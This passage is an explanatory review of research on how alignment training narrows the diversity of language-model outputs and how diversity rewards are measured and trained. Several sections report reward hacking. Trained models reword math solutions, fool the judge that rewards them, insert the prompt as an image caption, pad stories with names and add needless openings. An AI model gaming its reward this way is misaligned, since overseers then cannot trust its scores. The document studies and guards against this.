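Removing the reasoning restored about 84% of the lost embedding distance for Reddit posts. But the wording score fell from 0.78 to 0.56, and the quality rating on CNN/Daily Mail dropped by 48%. Some of the summaries were probably poor in different ways, so the restored distance on these tasks may not reflect variety that anyone would want. On most of the other tasks, the distance changed little.

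### Separating removed errors from narrower answers

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance twice, once for all outputs (Dₐ) and once for correct outputs only (D꜀). The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

$$\text{share}=\frac{D_c(\text{base})-D_c(\text{tuned})}{D_a(\text{base})-D_a(\text{tuned})}$$

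If the distance falls by 0.20 for all outputs (from 0.30 to 0.10) and by 0.12 for correct ones (from 0.20 to 0.08), the fall among correct outputs is 0.12/0.20, or 60%, of the total. The remaining 40% comes from removing wrong answers.

| Task | Loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
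| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The IFEval result is the most worrying for users. An IFEval answer is correct if it obeys rules such as a word limit, and its content is otherwise fairly free. When correct answers become less varied, users lose content that the prompt allowed. On HumanEval, by contrast, the embedding distance suggests that training mostly removed broken programs.

A measure of code structure complicates the HumanEval result. Think's correct programs had an average structural distance of 0.53, which Karouzos and colleagues contrast with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models. But the 0.89 comes from MBPP, a different set of problems, so the size of the gap is unclear. Text embeddings may also miss structural differences between programs.

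The loss of diversity among correct answers matters in practice when people use *majority voting*, which means sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. That comparison exaggerates the effect of diversity, because Think was already at 93% and could gain at most 7 points. Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and Think without reasoning both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the other model gained 7. This is some evidence that the embedding distance measures something useful, but the two models differ in more than their diversity.

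Stories and advice have no answer key, so nobody can divide their losses this way. Effective semantic diversity, which Shypula and colleagues use, has the same problem outside code. The best available evidence for stories is that judges strongly preferred the aligned models' versions, even though these were more alike.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Comparing an aligned model with its base model shows how much variety training removed, but not whether the aligned model's answers are unusually uniform. *Artificial Hivemind* claimed more broadly that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests. The researchers collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew 50 answers per prompt from each model and compared the answers' embeddings.

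The best-known example used 25 models and a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. The original version of the paper reported that the 1,250 answers formed only two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In another test, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct style of answer.

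The paper's main baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is about 0.11. In September 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* argued that this baseline is far too low, because almost any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and vocabulary. It instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It took these answers from 43 of the original study's models and identified different ideas in two ways. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer for 15 prompts, and a clustering program grouped the answers' embeddings for 50 prompts.

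Both methods gave a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. *Artificial Hivemind* treats 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but many pairs with different ideas scored higher.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two answers from one model (original study) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

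Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

This gap is large by a rough calculation. If 20% of different-idea pairs and all same-idea pairs exceed 0.8, at least 52% of all pairs would have to share an idea for the total to reach 61%. With 32% instead of 20%, the minimum is 43%. Two equally common ideas per prompt would produce about that much repetition. The calculation mixes pairs from one model with pairs from a pool of models, so a model's consistent style could account for some of the gap.

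The new comparison also depends on what counts as a different idea. If the labeller treated a river and a stream as separate ideas, the different-idea pairs would include near-duplicates and their similarity would be too high. The clustering method doesn't need a labeller, but it relies on the same embeddings it is supposed to check.

### What survives of the river metaphor

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeated the time prompt with 15 newer commercial models. A language model then recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used more than one metaphor. In the original study's data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and a weaver in 3.3%.

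The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more repetitive. Counting every metaphor in every answer gives an effective number of 6.23 metaphors, but most of the rare metaphors come from 132 answers that listed several options. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river and the effective number was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

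Time may also be an unusually repetitive subject. Of 12 subjects that the researchers chose in advance, it produced the most similar answers within each model. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a group of human writers might also choose that comparison often. In the test of similarity between models, the 50 most similar answers came from eight models. The lowest possible number is one, and about 22 would be expected if the model made no difference to the answer. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for a set of varied writers.

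A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* appeared in October 2026. It doesn't cite the critique, so it isn't a direct reply. It now describes a secondary cluster around the weaver and leaves open whether the repetition comes from pretraining, alignment or something else. It also lists as future work a comparison with models that can't yet follow instructions. Without that comparison, the study can't show that alignment training caused the behavior it describes in current models.

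One part of the study bears on training. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores equally good answers differently, preference tuning can magnify the difference. But correlations with human ratings would fall somewhat even for a good reward model, because selecting answers with similar ratings leaves less real variation to predict.

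### Whether prompts can restore variety

*Artificial Hivemind* found that most answers were still similar under min-p sampling, a decoding method promoted as increasing diversity, and originally concluded that the lack of diversity had to be fixed in training. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that the failure of one method is weak evidence about others. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem at inference time alone, but they tested only the removal of reasoning, so the same objection applies.

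The critique also tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for surprising imagery. It raised the effective number of directions in each model's embeddings, a measure similar to the Vendi Score, from 17.4 to 28.9. Among answers with a classifiable idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34%.

The effective number of ideas changed much less, rising from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify about doubled. Some of those answers may contain original ideas and others may be obscure. The researchers didn't measure quality, so the experiment shows that prompts can change diversity scores but not that they restore the variety people want.

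### Comparing models with people

The critique reports an attempt to collect human answers to three prompts from crowd workers, who were suspected of generating most of the answers with a language model. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing human answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt has about three answers from different people. The paper also samples 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models.

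The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. The gap between different models and different people is therefore 0.093. The gap is 0.200 when one model is compared with different people, but slightly more than half of that comes from asking one source repeatedly, and a person asked the same question 50 times would probably also repeat themselves.

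As Davey and colleagues argue, the larger gap is relevant if millions of people ask one model their questions instead of asking one another. The smaller gap is the better test of whether models as a group are more alike than people are.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect similarity. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model and several people hardly changed, whether they measured it with embeddings or with shared sequences of characters. The cut is an imperfect control because it shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so the comparison was often between a model's introduction and a person's complete answer.

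Low similarity between models was sometimes a sign of failure. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than people, and all eight included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. The better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language were compared with people's. Greater skill may reduce variety partly by removing mistakes, as in the Olmo 3 results, but the study was observational and can't establish the cause.

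These figures can't be compared directly with the Olmo 3 results, because the studies used different prompts and different embedding models. Subtracting similarity from 1 gives a distance of 0.343 for people and 0.143 for a single model, close to the Olmo 3 averages of 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 for Think. This match doesn't establish that alignment took the model from a human level of variety to a much lower one. Testing that would require scoring people, the base model and the aligned model together. Even then, an equal distance for people and the base model wouldn't mean equal variety, since part of the base model's distance comes from errors that people wouldn't make.

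### What a validated measure would need

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* argues that nobody has validated a measure of similarity in meaning for the prompts and the scale at which researchers now use it. It proposes the following test:

- Use open-ended prompts from real users, current embedding models and many answers per prompt.
- Have people judge how similar the answers are.
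- Check which measure best matches those judgements, including embedding similarity, language-model judges, wording scores and counts of human-made categories.
- Set any threshold for "similar" from the human judgements, not by convention.

The critique also calls for human answers to the same prompts, with checks that people wrote them, and for summaries that show rare answers as well as the average. Drawing conclusions about alignment would also require answers from the base model and from each later stage of training.

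### Conflicting results for image generators

The same reasoning applies to image generators tuned with rewards. If viewers in one study see less variety after tuning, while the generator in another study keeps nearly all of its LPIPS and DINO distance, both results could be right.

The difference in measures is the easiest explanation to check, because each team can score its existing pictures with the other's method. LPIPS responds to colours and positions, so ten portraits of one face in different poses could score as diverse even though viewers would notice the repeated face. If the results still disagree, the prompts may explain why. A prompt that specifies the style and setting allows less variety to begin with, so alignment training has less to remove.

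Comparing the tuning methods takes more work because both have to start from the same generator and use the same prompts. They should also be compared at equal reward because, as with RL-Zero, a method that improves the pictures only slightly may preserve variety just by changing little. Another reason to expect different results is that some methods adjust the starting noise for each picture and leave the generator's weights alone.

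### From score patterns to conclusions

| Pattern | Justified reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Wording score rises, embedding distance falls | The answers are closer in content or style, despite a wider range of phrases | Whether the base model's texts repeated themselves; how people group the answers |
| Embedding distance falls, but answers contradict one another | The answers share a topic or style but disagree on some statements | Whether the contradictions are errors or coherent positions |
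| Distance falls for all answers but hardly at all for correct ones | Training mainly removed errors | The same prompts, with equal numbers of correct answers from each model |
| Distance also falls among correct answers | Training narrowed the acceptable answers | Whether users wanted the lost variety |
| Distance rises while quality falls | Some of the new variety may be broken text | The score for acceptable answers only |
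| Distance rises, but the number of ideas doesn't | Style or detail changed more than the ideas did | A sample of answers that the labeller couldn't classify |
| Similarity is high, with no comparison | None about collapse | Different ideas for the same prompt, and human answers |
| Models are more alike than people | Models are less varied than those people, for whatever reason | The base model on the same prompts |
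| Diversity and quality both stay the same | Training may have had little effect | Diversity at equal reward or quality |
| LPIPS and DINO distances hold, but viewers see less variety | Something that these distances barely register became more uniform | Named attributes and faces |

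## What happens when a diversity score is used as a training reward

Developers who want a model to give more varied answers can add a diversity score to its training reward. The human tests described so far show that a score and human judgement tend to agree on outputs from existing models, but they don't show whether training on the score works. Training changes the model in whatever way raises the score most easily, and people may not see that change as more variety.

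In the earlier example of four texts answering one prompt, the mean embedding distance was 0.30 when the texts expressed two ideas and 0.40 when they expressed four. A model that usually expresses two ideas could reach 0.40 by finding two more, or by keeping the same two and varying the style enough to add 0.1 to every distance. Both get the same reward, and varying the style is usually easier. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called *reward hacking*. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside diversity research, in which a reward for good reasoning rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero.

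### Different ways to solve a problem

Mathematics is a useful place to study this, because researchers can set wrong answers aside and look only at how the correct solutions differ. In June 2026, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* introduced *approach-level diversity*, which is variety in strategy among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

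- **Mathematical tools**, such as algebra or geometry.
- **How the problem is set up**, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly.
- **Viewpoint**, such as working with coordinates or reasoning from the figure itself.

Differences in wording, notation or layout don't count.

Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged whether two correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. They labelled 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems, with two people labelling each pair. The two labels agreed 80% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

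A language-model judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels for 85% of the pairs. This doesn't show that it is better than a person, because the 80% agreement between annotators compares two individuals, while the 85% compares the judge with settled labels. The judge matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators agreed, but only 6 of the 16 on which they disagreed. It is reliable when the difference is clear, but there is no evidence that it can decide close cases.

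### Telling two approaches from three

The researchers then used the judge to test five standard measures, including bigram distance, Self-BLEU and embedding distance. They selected 469 problems with at least three workable approaches, had three base models solve them, and used the judge to group the correct solutions by approach. Each comparison used two sets of four solutions, with one more approach in one set than in the other. A measure passed if it gave the set with more approaches the higher score.

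With letters standing for approaches, the sets looked like this:

| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | AAAA | AABB | 0 of 6, then 4 of 6 |
| Two approaches or three | AABB | AABC | 4 of 6, then 5 of 6 |
| Three approaches or four | AABC | ABCD | 5 of 6, then 6 of 6 |

The measures did well on the first comparison and much worse on the other two. For scores that average over pairs, part of the drop is arithmetic, because moving from one approach to two changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one. Noise in the distances can more easily hide these smaller changes.

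The distances are also a poor measure of how much solutions differ in approach. Correct solutions to one problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. In the median problem, a typical word in one solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions. Small rewrites, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. A model in training could learn to make such rewrites to raise its diversity score without varying its approach.

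### Training that kept its score and lost approaches

The researchers trained four versions each of two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. One version received a reward only for correct answers, and the other three received an extra reward for diversity. One of those three used DQO, introduced in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, which rewards embedding diversity. The other two used DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which can reward either varied wording or varied equations.

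The table shows the average number of approaches the judge found in 16 correct solutions, and the 3B model's accuracy on olympiad problems at the first attempt.

| Reward | Accuracy, 3B | Approaches, 3B | Approaches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 27.8% | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
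| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model. For the 3B model, the three diversity methods ended between 1.52 and 1.88, some above and some below ordinary training. Those differences are mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, all four methods averaged between 1.61 and 1.75, with overlapping ranges. Coverage also fell when measured with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, from 2.13 to between 1.71 and 1.79.

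DIVER nevertheless kept up the scores it was rewarding. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, its wording score rose, and about 81% of the rise came from solutions that used the same approach but had become less alike in wording. DIVER guards against reward hacking by giving the diversity reward only to correct solutions and reducing that reward's weight as training goes on. The correctness requirement stops the model from earning the reward with varied mistakes, but the model can still easily earn it by rewording correct solutions.

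The lost approaches would have been useful. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common answer. Accuracy was 65.2% when all 16 solutions used one approach and 71.6% when they used four. But the trained 3B models were more likely than the base model to solve an olympiad problem at least once in 32 attempts, so the narrowing didn't cancel out the benefits of training. The approaches were counted only on problems that every 3B version could solve often enough to give 16 correct solutions, so the results may differ on harder problems.

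### Rewarding the judge's own count

If rewording fools the standard measures, an obvious remedy is to reward the number of approaches that a judge finds. The researchers tried this with the 3B model, using a cheaper open-weight judge, Qwen3.5, because running GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. For each problem, the judge grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of n earned a diversity reward of

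$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A group of n solutions therefore earns √n in total. Eight correct solutions that share one approach earn 2.8 in total, two groups of four earn 4, and four groups of two earn 5.7. The researchers also tried a smoothed version and a steeper one, 1/n.

| Reward | Approaches found by GPT-5.2 | Approaches found by Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
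| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

The method did about as well as ordinary training when Qwen3.5, the judge that gave the rewards, counted the approaches. But GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, found fewer approaches than after ordinary training in all three versions. GPT-5.2 also found more approaches than Qwen3.5 in solutions from models trained without the judge reward, but fewer in solutions from models trained with it. Most likely, the model had learned to produce differences that Qwen3.5 counts as new approaches and GPT-5.2 does not.

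The researchers did not check this by hand. The 80 labelled pairs came from base models, so GPT-5.2's accuracy on the trained models' solutions is unknown, and the researchers don't report comparing Qwen3.5 with those labels. The experiment also used only one model size, and a better judge might be harder to exploit. Still, it shows that a judge's count is weak evidence of success once a model has been trained to increase it.

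### What an image reward left open

T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues' method for varying images in an aspect the user names, provides an unusually clear record of reward hacking. The image generator stays unchanged while a language model learns to write several versions of the user's prompt. The model's diversity reward is a TPIPS-based Vendi Score for the named aspect.

Khanuja and colleagues trained the prompt writer four times, adding one penalty each time. In the table, "match" is the probability that a model answers yes when asked whether the picture shows the original prompt, and "preference" is a network's prediction of how much people would like the picture.

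| Reward | Diversity | Match | Preference | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Diversity only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| With a penalty for poor match | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| With a length penalty as well | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| With a preference penalty as well | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

Rewarding diversity alone nearly doubled the diversity score, but the pictures stopped following the prompt, and their match score fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The first penalty applies when a picture matches the prompt less well than the generator's ordinary pictures do. It has a weight of 2, so a drop that large would lower the reward by roughly 1.3 points, far more than the 0.28 gained in diversity. With this penalty, the match score recovered almost completely.

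The prompt writer then began writing very long prompts, averaging 123 words, which added unrequested changes. Some image generators also cut off text beyond a fixed length. Each new prompt can be up to 20 words longer than the original, and the second penalty applies to any excess.

Once long prompts were ruled out, the prompt writer started adding instructions to show the user's original prompt as a caption inside the picture. This raised the match score without making the picture a better illustration of the prompt. The preference score fell, so Khanuja and colleagues added a third penalty, for pictures with a preference score below the generator's usual level.

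The final version raised diversity by 0.12, about 43% of the gain from the diversity-only reward. Khanuja and colleagues report that, even with this reward, the prompt writer begins adding extra people or too much detail if training continues. A version of T-DIG that edits existing pictures needed another penalty, because replacing the whole picture was an easy way to raise diversity.

A new group of raters compared sets of four pictures, giving about 2,400 ratings, and found T-DIG's set more varied in the requested respect in 64% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the generator and the competing method. The fairest test of the reward is the comparison with the same prompt writer before training. In that comparison, T-DIG's set was both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt in 48% to 58% of cases. Because the remaining cases include ties and split votes, training still seems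 to have helped, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary sampling suggests.

### Stories that people found more varied

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, from October 2026, reports a clearer success. Its method, DivLM, first trains a base model on fiction, then adds part of the weight change that instruction tuning had made to the original model. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, generating ten stories per prompt. A judge labels each story's genre, tone and style (mainly description, action or dialogue), and the reward is highest when the ten stories are spread evenly across the labels. The reward is also higher when names don't recur across stories. A story earns the diversity reward only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, has a proper ending, and contains no comments addressed to the user.

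The part of the reward that covered names at first penalised the average repetition of a story's names, so the model could lower the penalty by adding many new ones. If a story's only name appears in all ten stories, its repetition is 100%, but adding nine unique names lowers the average to 10%. With this reward, the number of different names in a set of ten stories rose from 28 to 62. The researchers then capped the number of names that counted, which kept the total at 26 and cut the number of repeated names from 4.7 to 1.5.

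Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on scales from 1 to 5. They compared DivLM with DQO and DDPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to unusual answers. All three methods started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Human quality rating | Human diversity rating | DivLM's diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
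| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

DivLM's stories were as good as DQO's and clearly more varied. The raters didn't see stories from the original instruction-tuned model, so their ratings don't directly measure how much DivLM improved on it. But DQO is a reasonable substitute because its stories scored almost the same as the original model's on the automatic measures (0.378 for the diversity reward and 0.125 for embedding distance).

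DDPO had the highest embedding distance, but people rated its stories well below DivLM's for diversity and only slightly above DQO's. The diversity reward ranked the three methods in the same order as people did, though it scored DDPO close to DivLM. The researchers suggest that poor quality lowered people's diversity ratings, and under 2% of DDPO's stories passed the check for a proper ending. The automatic measures may also have counted the broken text as variety. Asking people to rate only sets of similar quality would help separate these two explanations.

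The researchers also trained a version of DivLM with embedding distance as the diversity reward. It reached an embedding distance of 0.230, about the same as the full method, but scored only 0.486 for variety of genre, tone, style and names, compared with the full method's 0.705. Its tone and style were less varied than before reinforcement learning. Someone evaluating both versions by embedding distance alone would have judged them equally good.

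### One model with several numbered roles

Training for variety can also worsen the single best answer, which is what most users want for a factual question. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by letting the user switch variety on. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer gets a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five, so one eccentric answer can't raise the reward for the whole set. Without a role, the model is meant to behave as usual.

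An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt using five answers from the original model. The threshold is the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5. An answer can therefore score below the original model's average and still qualify, though a separate reward for quality discourages this.

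Qwen3-8B trained with MoDA gave 40 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with 18 from the original model. On a set of open-ended prompts, embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 63% to 73%. A version trained without the quality threshold, which rewarded only diversity, had the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when the roles were switched on.

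The evidence is weaker for the version of the model that reasons before answering. Its embedding distance on the open-ended prompts reached 0.91, roughly the distance *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found between answers to different prompts, although with another embedding model. On NoveltyBench prompts, its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of its answers may have drifted away from the question. The quality figure reported alongside the open-ended prompts wouldn't show this, because it is benchmark accuracy without roles, not a rating of the varied answers.

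Some reward hacking also remained. Another model, GLM-4-9B, began adding needless openings such as "As a model..." when trained, and the quality scorer didn't penalise them. Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14. The paper reports no human ratings of diversity, so MoDA's gains have less support than DivLM's.

An earlier method, from Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan's *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), does not reward a diversity score. It divides attempts at a problem among different modes of reasoning, using either specialist models or a prefix for each mode. On one collection of reasoning problems, fine-tuning a model this way improved efficiency fourfold over standard training and raised the highest success rate that repeated attempts could reach.

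### Safeguards for diversity rewards

The evaluation should use a different kind of measure from the one used as a reward, because two embedding-based scores may share a weakness, as may two judges with the same instructions. Researchers should also compute the evaluation measure several times during training. In the mathematics experiment with the 1/√n reward, the rewarding judge's count fell by 18% and the separate judge's by 38%, and the two began to diverge within the first few steps. An early divergence like this is a reason to stop and read the outputs.

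People have to judge outputs produced after training, because training may have led the model to produce outputs that the measure scores wrongly. The most informative comparison is between outputs from the same model before and after training, with raters who don't know which are which. Of the studies above, only T-DIG's comes close to this design. Researchers need to repeat the ratings whenever they change the reward or train for longer.

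Quality checks should cover the same varied outputs as the diversity score, and an average may not be enough. One T-DIG user asked for an alien on a cloud, unnoticed by the people below. The pictures became more varied but lost both details. A score for the whole prompt can stay fairly high when an image misses one requirement, so checking each requirement separately is safer.

How a reward combines quality and diversity also matters. If the two are added, the result depends on their weights. In the MoDA experiments, a low weight for diversity had little effect and higher ones damaged accuracy when the roles were on. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, instead multiplies the training signal for high-quality images by a diversity score, so neither score can simply outweigh the other. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the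 diversity score. It treats the reward as uncertain, since people's preferences are ambiguous and reward models make mistakes, and argues that varied answers are then the rational choice. The model then has no diversity score to exploit, but developers still have to describe the uncertainty correctly.
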